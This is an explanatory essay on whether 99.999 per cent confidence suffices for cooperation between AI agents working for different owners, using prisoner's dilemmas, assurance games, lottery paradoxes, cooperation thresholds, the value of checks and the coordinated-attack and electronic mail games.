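# Near-Certain Trust Between AI Agents: Whether 99.999 Per Cent Confidence Is Enough for Cooperation

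## What does it mean for one AI agent to be 99.999 per cent sure of another?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal on somebody's behalf and chooses its own actions, such as placing orders, moving files or negotiating prices. When two agents work for different owners, each may need the other to do its part of a job, and neither can usually be certain that the other will. How they should act is mostly a question for game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on several parties. Defining "certain" also involves logic and epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge).

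Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, expect such encounters to become more common, and the stakes to rise, as AI systems control more of the world. As an example of how badly programs can interact, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 9 per cent in a very short time. High-frequency trading algorithms played a major role in the crash.

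An agent's credence in a claim is the probability, p, that it assigns to that claim. Its residual doubt is d = 1 − p. At 99.999 per cent credence, the doubt is 0.00001, or one chance in 100,000.

### Two games

Suppose agent A works for a wholesaler and agent B for a chain of shops. The firms share a customer database full of errors, and each agent has promised to clean one half. Both firms start from a payoff of 1. Each clean half adds 2 for both of them, and cleaning costs 3 to whichever firm does it. If both agents keep the promise, each firm ends with 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. If only A does, the wholesaler ends with 0 and the shops with 3. (A's payoff comes first in each cell.)

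| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting here means leaving one's half dirty. It earns A one unit more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Yet both firms prefer mutual cooperation, which earns them 2 each, to mutual defection, which earns them 1 each. The four payoffs are usually called temptation (3), reward (2), punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0).

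The firms' second job is to switch their ordering systems to a new format at midnight. If both agents switch, each firm gains 1. If only one switches, its firm loses a night's orders, worth M. A firm whose agent doesn't switch gets 0.

| | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 1, 1 | −M, 0 |
| **A does not act** | 0, −M | 0, 0 |

*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses these payoffs, with M very large, for two generals who win only if they attack together. This is an assurance game, because A has no temptation to cheat and would act if it were assured that B would too.

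The problem remains even when both agents have good intentions. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the lower of the two is the quality of the whole service. Each agent cares about the overall quality, so its score is that quality plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each scores 9, but an agent that drops to 6 scores 10. The other then does better by dropping to 5. The only equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone, is for both to choose zero.

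### Sure of what?

The same credence can be enough to settle whether A should cooperate in one game and be useless in the other, so "99.999 per cent sure of B" is incomplete without specifying what A believes about B.

It may be that B will cooperate whatever A does. In the assurance game that is the right thing to be sure of. In the prisoner's dilemma it is no help at all: cooperating earns A 1.99998 on average and defecting earns 2.99998. More trust of this kind never closes the gap in a single encounter. (Repetition can. If each agent cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after, cooperation pays for agents that give enough weight to the future.)

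A might instead be sure that B will do as A does. Cooperating then seems to earn 1.99998 and defecting only 1.00002, so cooperating looks better. Human beings rarely have grounds for such a belief, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people copy software all the time, and two owners may well deploy near-copies of one agent. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether A may reason this way. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one should expect on learning that one has done it, favours cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and A's choice does not cause B's, so it favours defecting. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, side with defection for a further reason. They argue that acting alike is a conclusion about what rational players end up doing, so a player considering a different choice cannot assume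 that the other would change too. This argument seems strong for two strangers who merely face the same problem. It is weaker for two runs of the same code, because the code would make their choices match whatever it output, though a causal decision theorist would still favour defecting.

The 99.999 per cent could instead be A's confidence that B runs the program B's owner has shown it. The simplest way to use this access is to write a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both owners submit this program, neither gains by switching to another. But a difference of one character is enough to prevent cooperation, and if B runs a different program from the one shown, A can't rely on anything it inferred from the text. Even if A is right about which program B runs, that program may defect.

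The last candidate is that B will stay reliable through updates, new instructions and odd inputs. Being 99.999 per cent sure of B's next action is much weaker than being 99.999 per cent sure of its next year. If B has one chance in 100,000 of failing at each action, independently, and takes a thousand actions a day, its chance of a year without failure is about 2.6 per cent.

### Three meanings of "certain"

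In game theory, a state is a complete description of a possible situation, including what each player has learned. A's information rules out some states, and A knows a claim if it is true in every state that remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) calls this hard information, meaning that it is never false, the player is aware of having it, and no later news can overturn it. The standard example is a player's knowledge of their own choice. Beliefs are soft because they can be false and are open to revision. Morris and Shin observe that every player knows anything that is true in every state, but that beliefs from empirical sources usually carry no "iron-clad guarantee". A's opinion of B is nearly always a belief from such sources.

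Even a credence of exactly 1 is not quite knowledge, and Dekel and Gul distinguish the two by reserving the word "certainty" for belief with probability 1. A pointer on a smooth dial has probability zero of stopping at exactly noon, yet it might stop there, so "it will not stop at noon" has probability 1 without being true in every state. With finitely many states, each of positive probability, any claim with probability 1 is true in every state. Even then, an agent that has left the bad case off its list of states will assign probability 1 to a falsehood without breaking any rule of probability.

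For a logician, being certain of a claim means having a proof of it. Probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, but a claim can also have probability 1 without being provable. For example, A could assign 1 to "B will cooperate", which logic alone cannot prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), a conclusion follows from its premises exactly when *every* probability function that gives the premises 1 also gives the conclusion 1. A's own assignment is only one probability function, so A can be certain of a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. Even if A proves something about B's source code, applying the proof to the machine A is dealing with requires the empirical premise that the machine runs that code.

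Epistemologists mostly use "knowledge" in its ordinary sense, in which being 99.999 per cent confident of something may not amount to knowing it. Someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery of 100,000 has a credence of 99.999 per cent before the draw that it will lose, yet she hesitates to say she knows it will. After the draw, she readily says she knows it lost once a newsreader has announced the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains the difference by a rule that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, and so invite the question "How do you know?". They can answer by citing perception, testimony or memory, but apparently not long odds.

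Ebert et al. (2018) list eight philosophers who endorse the intuition that a ticket holder does not know her ticket will lose, and say that there are many others, though some hold that she does know. Siding with the majority casts doubt on much else that people claim to know. Hawthorne's (2004) *Knowledge and Lotteries* is about the puzzle that people deny knowing that a ticket will lose but claim to know ordinary things that entail it. For example, if the ticket holder knows that she cannot afford a long holiday this year, it follows that her ticket will not win. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits Jonathan Vogel with stressing how many everyday beliefs are like beliefs about lotteries. Someone who parks a car, for instance, in effect enters a draw in which the "winners" have their cars stolen.

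So ordinary knowledge is not the same as very high probability. Newsreaders may misread numbers more often than once in 100,000 broadcasts, yet people still learn results from them. Even probability 1 doesn't guarantee knowledge, because in a lottery with infinitely many tickets, each ticket could have probability 1 of losing although one of them wins. An owner who trusts B only because one agent in 100,000 of its type goes wrong is like a ticket holder who believes their ticket will lose only because of the odds. An owner who has inspected B has a better reason to trust it, though their confidence may be no higher.

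### Many small doubts

Someone who knows X and knows Y can combine them and know both, but someone who is highly confident of each can be less confident that both are true. The chance that at least one of k beliefs is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. If each belief has a probability d of being false, the probability that all k are true is therefore at least 1 − kd.

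This is a special case of a theorem, first established by Patrick Suppes, that the doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument never exceeds the sum of the doubts about its premises. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs each of them, some probability function makes the doubt about the conclusion equal to that sum. Here, this happens when no two failures can occur together. Without information about how the failures are related, A can count only on the conclusion having a probability of at least 1 − kd.

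| Agents, each with d = 0.00001 | Guaranteed chance that all are sound | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if all share the same possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.99999 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.99999 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.99999 |

The philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox appeared in print in 1961. *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) quotes a version with a million tickets, but 100,000 are enough here. Suppose that a credence of 99.999 per cent is enough to accept a statement. In a fair lottery with 100,000 tickets and one winner, one should then accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. If one may also combine accepted statements, one must accept that no ticket will win, which contradicts the rules of the lottery. Kyburg's solution was to reject the rule that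 accepted statements may always be combined. One could instead accept only what is completely certain, but Kyburg replied that this would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

If A is 99.999 per cent sure of each of 100,000 agents, and their trustworthiness is independent, the expected number of untrustworthy agents is 100,000 × 0.00001 = 1. The chance that all are trustworthy is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one is untrustworthy is about 63 per cent.

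The parallel with the lottery is slightly loose, because nothing guarantees that any agent is bad. There is a 37 per cent chance that none is, a 37 per cent chance that exactly one is, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more are. If A accepts "this one is sound" for every agent, at least one of those beliefs is probably false, but A has not yet contradicted itself. The full paradox, at the same standard of acceptance, needs about 1.15 million agents, when A can also be 99.999 per cent sure that at least one is bad. Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, has the same structure but uses no probabilities. An author believes every statement in a book, yet writes in the preface that some errors must remain. Makinson judged the author rational despite the inconsistency.

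How the failures are linked matters as much as how likely they are. If each of 100,000 agents has a one in 100,000 chance of being bad, the expected number of bad agents is 1, whether or not their failures are linked. But if all the agents are copies of one program with one possible flaw, there is a 99.999 per cent chance that none is bad and one chance in 100,000 that all of them are. This difference matters a good deal to anyone who relies on the whole fleet at once.

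A needs to retain its small doubt about a partner instead of rounding 99.999 per cent up to certainty. Makinson describes a "quick and dirty" practice, with some appeal among computer scientists who work on inference for AI, in which a system treats any conclusion that passes a threshold as having probability 1 until something dislodges it. He finds this coarse, and here it would also mislead A. If A rounded up for each of 100,000 independent partners, it would be fully confident that all of them were sound, when that is more likely false than true.

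### Where a high credence may fall short

A fact is common knowledge between A and B when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This is stronger than what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* calls mutual knowledge, in which each knows the fact but may not know whether the other does.

A can be 99.999 per cent sure that B is trustworthy and still have reason not to cooperate. The stakes may be too high for even that much doubt. If A loses a million by acting alone in the assurance game, a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure means an average loss of 10, against an average gain of just under 1. Even a perfectly trustworthy B will not switch at midnight if it doubts that A will switch, or doubts that A expects B to. A also needs good evidence for the 99.999 per cent figure. A hundred jobs without a failure is not enough, because an agent that fails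 once in a thousand jobs will complete a hundred without failing about nine times out of ten.

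## How sure must an agent be before cooperation pays?

An agent's cooperation threshold is the lowest confidence at which its expected payoff from cooperating is at least as high as from not cooperating. An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The threshold can be far below 99.999 per cent in some games and above it in others, and some games have no threshold.

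### When the only risk is acting alone

In the assurance game, agent A must decide whether to switch ordering systems at midnight. Let p be its credence that B will switch. If A switches, it gains 1 with probability p and loses M with probability 1 − p. If it stays put, it gets 0. Switching therefore pays when

p − (1 − p)M ≥ 0, or p ≥ M/(M + 1).

This is equivalent to p/(1 − p) ≥ M, where the left side is the odds that B will switch. At 99.999 per cent the odds are 99,999 to 1, so A should switch as long as the loss from failure is at most 99,999 times the gain from success.

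| Loss from acting alone (success brings 1) | Cooperation threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 99,999 | 0.99999 |
| 999,999 | 0.999999 |

The sociologist Coleman gives the same rule for people in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*. He describes placing trust as a bet, which a person who neither seeks nor avoids risk should take if the odds of winning exceed the possible loss divided by the possible gain. In one of his examples, an Amsterdam shipyard would not release a Norwegian owner's ship without £200,000 in cash, and the owner needed the money within half an hour. After a telephone call to the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon, the manager there arranged the payment in minutes, without a signed contract.

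Coleman does not put a figure on what the bank stood to gain. If it was £2,000, the loss was 100 times the gain and the manager needed to be about 99.01 per cent sure of the shipowner. If he was 99.999 per cent sure, a gain of just over £2 would have been enough. The manager knew the possible loss exactly, but the gain was future business, whose value he could only guess. An agent in his position is therefore unsure how much confidence it needs, as well as whether its partner will cooperate.

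The relevant credence is A's credence that everything the switch depends on will go right. Suppose the switch succeeds only if 1,000 independent partners all act, and A loses M if even one doesn't. If A is 99.999 per cent confident in each partner, its credence that all will act is only about 0.990. The odds fall to about 99.5 to 1, so A can tolerate a loss of only about 99 times the gain. To tolerate a loss of 99,999 times the gain, A would have to reduce its doubt about each partner to about one in 100 million. If the partners are copies that all act or all fail together, however, the odds remain 99,999 to 1.

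A can also trust an intermediary instead of B. The bank in Amsterdam paid the shipyard because Hambros asked it to, and Hambros would owe the money whatever the shipowner did. Coleman calls such an intermediary a guarantor and distinguishes it from an adviser, who recommends someone and risks only a reputation for good judgement. If the guarantor covers the whole loss, A needs to be sure of the guarantor but can be quite unsure of B.

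### Trust as a number

Gambetta (1988), in *Can we trust trust*, defines trust as a subjective probability, roughly how likely A thinks it is that B will do something that matters to A, before A can check. A trusts B enough to cooperate when this probability passes a threshold. Furlong, in a paper on trust in economic thought, calls the economists' version a "purely calculative theory", which assumes that people try to limit the resources they use to gather information and that they can attach a probability to any future event. Furlong suggests that a different account is better if some calculations are too hard for people even when they have the information. Computer programs have no trouble with the arithmetic, but the second assumption is as doubtful for them as for people, since an agent may have no sensible way to estimate the probability that B will still behave well after its next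 update.

Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), uses the term "cooperation threshold". The thesis aimed to define trust precisely enough to program it into an artificial agent. Its threshold depends on the risk in the situation and the other agent's competence. A later textbook chapter, *And so, to Calculations*, reduces the matter to how much trust an agent has and how much it needs.

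Marsh's trust values should not be read as credences, even though the account resembles Coleman's bet, because Marsh writes in *Can We See It?* that trust "isn't a probabilistic notion". But if agent A gives B a trust score of 0.9 without knowing how often partners with that score fail, A cannot tell whether to risk a loss of 5 or of 50. A single probability, however, hides the reason for the doubt. B might fail because it is unwilling or because it is unable. The reason doesn't affect the current decision, but it matters if A wants to reduce the doubt, because a larger reward might persuade a reluctant partner but would not fix a bug.

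### One prisoner's dilemma

Write T, R, P and S for the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma: temptation (3), reward (2), punishment (1) and sucker's payoff (0). Suppose first that B will cooperate with probability p whatever A does. Defecting then earns A more than cooperating by

p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S).

Both terms in brackets are positive, so the sum is positive for every p and this case has no threshold. With these payoffs, the sum is always 1.

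Now let p be A's credence that B's choice will match its own. If A cooperates, it gets R with probability p and S otherwise. If A defects, it gets P with probability p and T otherwise. Cooperating pays when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pP + (1 − p)T.

Moving everything that contains p to the left gives p[(T − S) + (R − P)] ≥ T − S, and so

p ≥ (T − S)/[(T − S) + (R − P)] = 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

This formula assumes that B is as likely to match cooperation as defection. If the two probabilities differ, A has to compare them. With these payoffs, A does at least as well by cooperating if that makes B at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than defecting would. A can therefore do better by defecting even when it is almost sure that B would return its cooperation. For example, if B is 99.999 per cent likely to cooperate when A does, but 60 per cent likely to cooperate when A defects, cooperating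 earns 1.99998 on average and defecting earns 2.2.

Douglas Hofstadter called cooperating because of such a match "superrationality". Oesterheld retells Hofstadter's thought experiment in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to each other. Each C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. Whatever the others do, a person earns more by sending D. But they earn $38 each if all send C and only $5 each if all send D. The organiser also tells them in the letter that they were chosen because they think about such problems in similar ways.

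Oesterheld gives no threshold for this game, but it can be calculated from the payoffs. If each of the other 19 people matches one's own choice with probability p, sending C earns 38p on average and sending D earns 5 + 38(1 − p). C is better when p exceeds 43/76, or about 0.57. A probability only slightly above one half is enough because a single choice is evidence about 19 other people.

An evidential decision theorist accepts these formulas whether B's choice matches A's because of shared code, similar training or B watching A. A causal decision theorist rejects them if B merely resembles A and decides separately, but accepts them if B responds to what A does. Suppose B looks at A's half of the customer database before starting on its own, and copies what it finds with a reliability of 75 per cent or more. A's choice then causes B's, so the causal theorist also accepts the threshold of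 0.75.

Oesterheld, who defends superrationality, doubts that it has much application on Earth. People usually have other evidence about what someone will do, so their own choice adds less evidence. If A has already seen a record of B's decision, A's own decision provides no further evidence about what B decided.

The argument applies more readily to copies of one AI agent, but copies may also match each other by defecting. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite Bell and colleagues (2021), who found that agents trained with softmax Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards and favours the better ones, behave more like causal reasoners. Other researchers have described learning methods that lead to evidential behaviour. Two copies that both reason causally will match almost perfectly by defecting, and earn 1 each. A matching probability of 99.999 per cent gives an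 agent a reason to cooperate only if its decision procedure takes that probability into account.

### Meeting the same partner again

Repetition lowers the threshold because A now has something to lose by defecting. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, so that the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). (A known last round changes the argument.) With probability p, B is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates until A defects and then defects for good. Otherwise B always defects. A can behave like a conditional cooperator itself or always defect. If δ is 0.9, the expected totals for A over ten rounds or so are:

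| | B cooperates until betrayed | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates until betrayed** | 20 | 9 |
| **A always defects** | 12 | 10 |

Against a conditional cooperator, cooperating costs A the difference T − R in the first round and gains it R − P in every later one. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Against a partner that always defects, cooperating costs A the difference P − S, once, because A defects from the second round on. Cooperating therefore pays when

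p[R − T + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)] ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

With δ = 0.9 this becomes 8p ≥ 1 − p, so the threshold is p = 1/9. An agent that thinks its partner is eight times as likely to be a hardened defector as a conditional cooperator should still cooperate in the first round.

With these payoffs the threshold simplifies to (1 − δ)/δ.

| Probability of another round | Expected rounds | Cooperation threshold |
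|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.667 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.111 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0101 |

So the difference between 99 and 99.999 per cent confidence matters only in a very narrow range of expected rounds. If A expects fewer than two rounds, neither is enough. If A expects 2.02 rounds, 99 per cent is enough, and with three rounds, 50 per cent is enough.

Economists have tested how well such thresholds predict what people do. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects in one-off and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They split the games into two groups, according to whether a belief of 50 per cent or less is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. In the first round of their seventh repeated game, 56 per cent of subjects cooperated if the threshold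 was that low, against 16 per cent if it was not. In their first game the figures were 54 and 36 per cent, so people seem to learn the risks by playing.

A low threshold did not guarantee cooperation, though. Three of the pooled settings had a 0.9 chance of another round but different payoffs, and Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula gives them thresholds of about 1, 11 and 22 per cent. First-round cooperation in the seventh game ranged from 30 to 87 per cent, above even the highest of these thresholds. On this calculation, anyone who knew how many others were cooperating should have cooperated too, yet in at least one setting most subjects defected. They may have been too pessimistic about their partners. They may also have had a good reason that the calculation leaves out, since a partner who cooperates in the first round may not keep cooperating until betrayed. If some partners cooperate twice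 and then cheat, the true threshold is higher.

In a large population, the same calculation gives the share of cooperators at which cooperating and defecting earn equally. Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma*, pairs players at random. Some always defect, and the others play tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move). If the share of tit-for-tat players is above the threshold, they earn more than defectors and their number grows until everyone cooperates, but if it is below, they die out. Kangas also shows that a fine on successful cheating lowers the threshold. In his example, with payoffs of 8, 6, 4 and 2 and a one in four chance that each round is the last, the threshold is a third without a fine and a fifth with a fine that halves the temptation payoff. An owner who cannot make an agent more confident of its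 partners may be able to use such a fine to lower the agent's threshold instead.

Such tipping points make cooperation fragile. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer (2015) in which players in a social network pass on news of each other's defections. As the game's conditions gradually changed, the largest group able to sustain cooperation suddenly fell from all the players to none.

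### When later dealings raise the threshold

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, A would lose its later gains by defecting, which gives it a reason to cooperate. In other situations, B's failure could take those gains away, and they then count against cooperating.

If A has to decide about the switch in the assurance game every night, and the gains and losses add up, n nights are worth n × [p − (1 − p)M] on average. The sign of this total doesn't depend on n, so the threshold is the same for a thousand nights as for one. The chance of at least one failure grows from 0.001 per cent on a single night to about 0.36 per cent over a year, but the expected gains grow just as fast.

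Suppose one failure would bankrupt the wholesaler, which could otherwise expect future profits of W from the rest of its business. A failure now costs M + W, so the threshold rises to (M + W)/(M + W + 1), and the more profitable the rest of the business, the surer A has to be of B. With a loss of 1,000 on the night itself, the threshold without bankruptcy is about 99.9 per cent. If bankruptcy would also destroy future profits of 200,000, the threshold is about 99.9995 per cent, and an agent that is 99.999 per cent sure should stay put.

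Suppose instead that the only profits at stake are those from further nights with B. The threshold then stays the same, because A could collect those profits only by taking the same risk again, but the arrangement's total value is now limited. If each night carries an independent doubt of one in 100,000, an average of 99,999 successful nights come before the first failure. If that failure ends everything, the arrangement is worth at most 99,999 − M however long it might have run, whereas with simple addition its value grows without limit. In a job of 1,000 steps that pays only if every step succeeds, one failure also wipes out what A has already earned. A should treat that job like the one with 1,000 partners, with a credence of about 0.990 that the whole job will succeed.

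### What a check is worth

Suppose A can find out for certain, before midnight, whether B will switch. If A was already going to switch, the check changes its action only when B will not switch. That happens with probability 1 − p and saves A the loss M, so the check is worth (1 − p)M. If A's credence is below the threshold, A was not going to switch, and the check lets it gain 1 with probability p. The check is then worth p, which is less than (1 − p)M for any p below the threshold. A perfect check is therefore never worth more than (1 − p)M.

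At 99.999 per cent confidence and a loss of 1,000, the check is worth 0.01, or one per cent of the gain from a successful switch. With a loss of 99,999, which puts that confidence exactly at the threshold, the check is worth almost the whole gain. Coleman similarly writes that people look for information to move their estimate of the probability as far as possible from the critical point where the decision could go either way.

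Real checks also make mistakes, and at high credence false alarms are the greater worry. Suppose a test catches every bad partner but also rejects 2 per cent of good ones. If a bad partner would cause a loss of 1,000, the test saves A 0.01 on average, but A loses about 0.02 because the test blocks some switches that would have succeeded, so A would do better without it even if running it took no resources.

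The limit of (1 − p)M applies to a check that only reveals what B was going to do, but B may behave better if it knows that A is checking. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, criticises Coleman's model for leaving out alternatives to trust, such as monitoring and insurance, and for taking the probability as given. In James's model, an employer can either trust a worker or pay to monitor them, and a worker caught shirking loses the wage. Workers are more likely to do the job when monitored, so the employer partly determines p. In the assurance game, deterrence adds little for an A that was already going to switch. Even a check that turned every failure into a success would be worth only (1 − p)(M + 1), compared with (1 − p)M without deterrence. For an agent whose confidence is well below its threshold, deterrence could account for most of the check's value.

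Over many rounds, an agent can check its partner's moves often at first and rarely later. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, define trust as this saving of effort. They note that checking what a partner has done can take a lot of effort, and that AI agents might have to simulate the partner's source code. In their model, players copy the strategies of more successful players. One strategy starts with tit-for-tat and verifies every move, which lowers its payoff. Once it has seen cooperative moves outnumber defections by a set margin, it cooperates and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

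When verifying a move used up a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation, ordinary tit-for-tat became much rarer and almost vanished from many assurance games. The trusting strategy could outcompete tit-for-tat in many of the games Perret and colleagues studied. It also raised overall cooperation, especially when players sometimes defected by accident. This held even though the population could include a strategy that behaved well until trusted and then cheated.

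This encouraging result depends on how much a cheat can take before the other agent checks. An agent that checks one round in ten will suffer about ten betrayals, on average, by the time it discovers one. If A loses a hundred times as much from each betrayal as it gains from a good round, its calculation must include a loss of about a thousand times that gain.

### Acting on what one does not know

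All these thresholds allow A to act on a claim that it does not know to be true. The philosophers John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argued in *Knowledge and Action* (2008) that one should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if one knows it. Lotteries seem to support them. Suppose a woman holds one of 100,000 tickets for a prize of £50,000 and sells it for a penny because, she says, it is going to lose. It almost certainly is, but her reasoning is bad. On Hawthorne and Stanley's view, it is bad because she doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

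Expected payoffs explain it equally well, because the ticket is worth 50p on average and a penny is too little. They also explain why selling the ticket for 60p would be sensible, which is awkward for the knowledge rule because she still doesn't know that the ticket will lose. A defender of the rule can reply that she does know that her chance of winning is one in 100,000, and that this is her reason for accepting 60p. In the same way, A may not know that B will switch, but it can know that B is 99.999 per cent likely to.

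The amended rule keeps the same thresholds but restricts which probabilities A may compare with them. If A has good records showing that one in 100,000 agents of B's type fails, it knows a probability and may act on it. A may not act on a figure of 99.999 per cent that only expresses its own confidence, because that figure gives it no information about B.

Knowledge without the arithmetic would not be a safe guide either. A might know, in the everyday sense, that B will switch, just as people know the result of a lottery from a newsreader. But if the loss from acting alone would be ten million times the gain, A should still not switch unless its doubt is below about one in ten million. Stanley has argued elsewhere that whether someone knows a thing depends partly on what is at stake for them, so he could say that A no longer knows when the stakes are this high. That would save the rule, but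 A would then have to work out its threshold before it could tell whether it knew.

A also does not need to know the exact probability that its partner will cooperate, only that it is above the threshold. If A would lose 100 times as much by acting alone as it would gain from cooperation, the threshold is about 99.01 per cent, so knowing that its partner is at least 99.9 per cent reliable is enough for A to act.

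## Can two agents that are nearly certain still fail to act together?

In the assurance game, how confident agent A is that B will switch at midnight depends on what A thinks B expects A to do, and the same is true of B. So both agents can be sure that switching together is a good idea, and that the other knows this, and still not switch.

### The two generals

The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses it in terms of knowledge. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops on either side of a valley where the enemy waits. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and any messenger may fail to get through. Neither general will attack unless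 he is sure the other will.

The first general sends a messenger to tell the second to attack at dawn. If the messenger arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that he knows, so the second sends a confirmation. If that arrives too, the second general doesn't know that it did, so the first must acknowledge it. Each delivery adds one more layer of "he knows that I know", but the general who sent the latest message still doesn't know whether it arrived.

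More messages cannot solve the problem. Suppose the generals follow rules under which neither ever attacks alone, and on some occasion both attack. If the last message that arrived had been lost instead, its sender would have seen exactly the same things and still attacked. The other general would then have to attack too, because neither ever attacks alone. So both would also attack with one message fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message, so both would attack even if none arrived. But the second general needs at least one message to learn that an attack makes sense. In the version Morris and Shin use, only the first general knows whether the enemy is off guard, so a second general who attacks without a message would also attack when the enemy is ready.

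Any rules that prevent a general from attacking alone therefore also prevent the generals from attacking together. In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues trace this to a lack of common knowledge. Under such rules, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. When delivery isn't guaranteed, messages can't add to what would be common knowledge without them.

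### Following a plan

This proof rules out a guarantee, but a small risk of failure may be acceptable. Morris and Shin therefore add probabilities and payoffs to the story, which also fits the two firms' agents. Suppose the switch makes sense only if a supplier's new system is ready, and only A can see whether it is. Let δ now be the chance that it is not ready, and ε the chance that the network loses any given message. Suppose also, for the moment, that both agents work for one owner, who gains 1 if both switch when the system is ready, and loses M if only one switches or if either switches when the system is not ready. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.00001 and M = 1,000, three possible plans compare as follows.

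| Plan | Average payoff | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A switches if the system is ready, B always switches | 1 − (M + 1)δ | −99.1 |
| A switches if the system is ready, B switches if it has heard from A | (1 − δ)(1 − (M + 1)ε) | 0.89099 |
| Each switches only if it has heard from the other | (1 − δ)(1 − ε)(1 − (M + 1)ε) | 0.89098 |

Perfect communication would earn 0.9, so the plan in the middle row loses only about one per cent of that. Making A wait for a confirmation is slightly worse. It prevents A from switching alone when A's message fails, but B will switch alone if the confirmation fails, which is almost equally likely.

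If both agents can be relied on to follow instructions, the problem is easy. In *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, Halpern describes the generals as a team with the same payoffs, playing against nature. Two servers in one company's data centre fit that description, but agents that work for different owners may have different payoffs.

### The electronic mail game

Suppose that each agent works for its own firm again, with the payoffs of the assurance game, and decides for itself after seeing its messages. Ariel Rubinstein published this game in 1989, with two players at computers. If the system is ready, A's computer sends B a message. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, so confirmations go back and forth until the network loses one.

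A state (n, m) means that A's computer has sent n messages and B's has sent m. Each agent sees only its own number.

| State | Supplier's system | Probability | With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | not ready | δ | 0.1 |
| (1, 0) | ready | (1 − δ)ε | 0.000009 |
| (1, 1) | ready | (1 − δ)(1 − ε)ε | 0.00000899991 |
| (2, 1) | ready | (1 − δ)(1 − ε)²ε | 0.00000899982 |
| (2, 2) | ready | (1 − δ)(1 − ε)³ε | 0.00000899973 |
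| … | ready | … | … |

When the system is ready, an average of 99,999 messages arrive before one fails, and there is a 99 per cent chance that at least 1,000 arrive. Yet neither agent ever switches. The argument starts with an agent that has no news, then moves to agents that have received progressively more messages.

1. If A has sent nothing, the system isn't ready and A stays put.
2. If B has sent nothing, it has received nothing. Either the system isn't ready or A's only message failed. The probability that it isn't ready is δ/(δ + (1 − δ)ε), or 99.991 per cent here. Even if B were sure that A would switch whenever the system was ready, switching would lose money on average, so B stays put.
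3. If A has sent one message and heard nothing back, either its message failed or B's reply did. The probabilities of these two events are in the ratio ε to (1 − ε)ε, so A's credence that its own message failed is 1/(2 − ε), or 0.5000025. In that case B has heard nothing and will stay put, by step 2. Switching is therefore worth at most 0.4999975 − 0.5000025 × 1,000, which is about −500, so A stays put.
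4. If B has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, its credence that the confirmation failed is again 1/(2 − ε). In that case A has sent only one message and will stay put, by step 3. So B stays put as well.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that has sent two messages, three, or any larger number. After 50,000 confirmations, A knows that the system is ready, knows that B knows, and so on through tens of thousands of layers. Its only doubt is whether B received the latest confirmation. But a B that didn't receive it would hold back, by the same reasoning applied one message earlier, so A holds back too.

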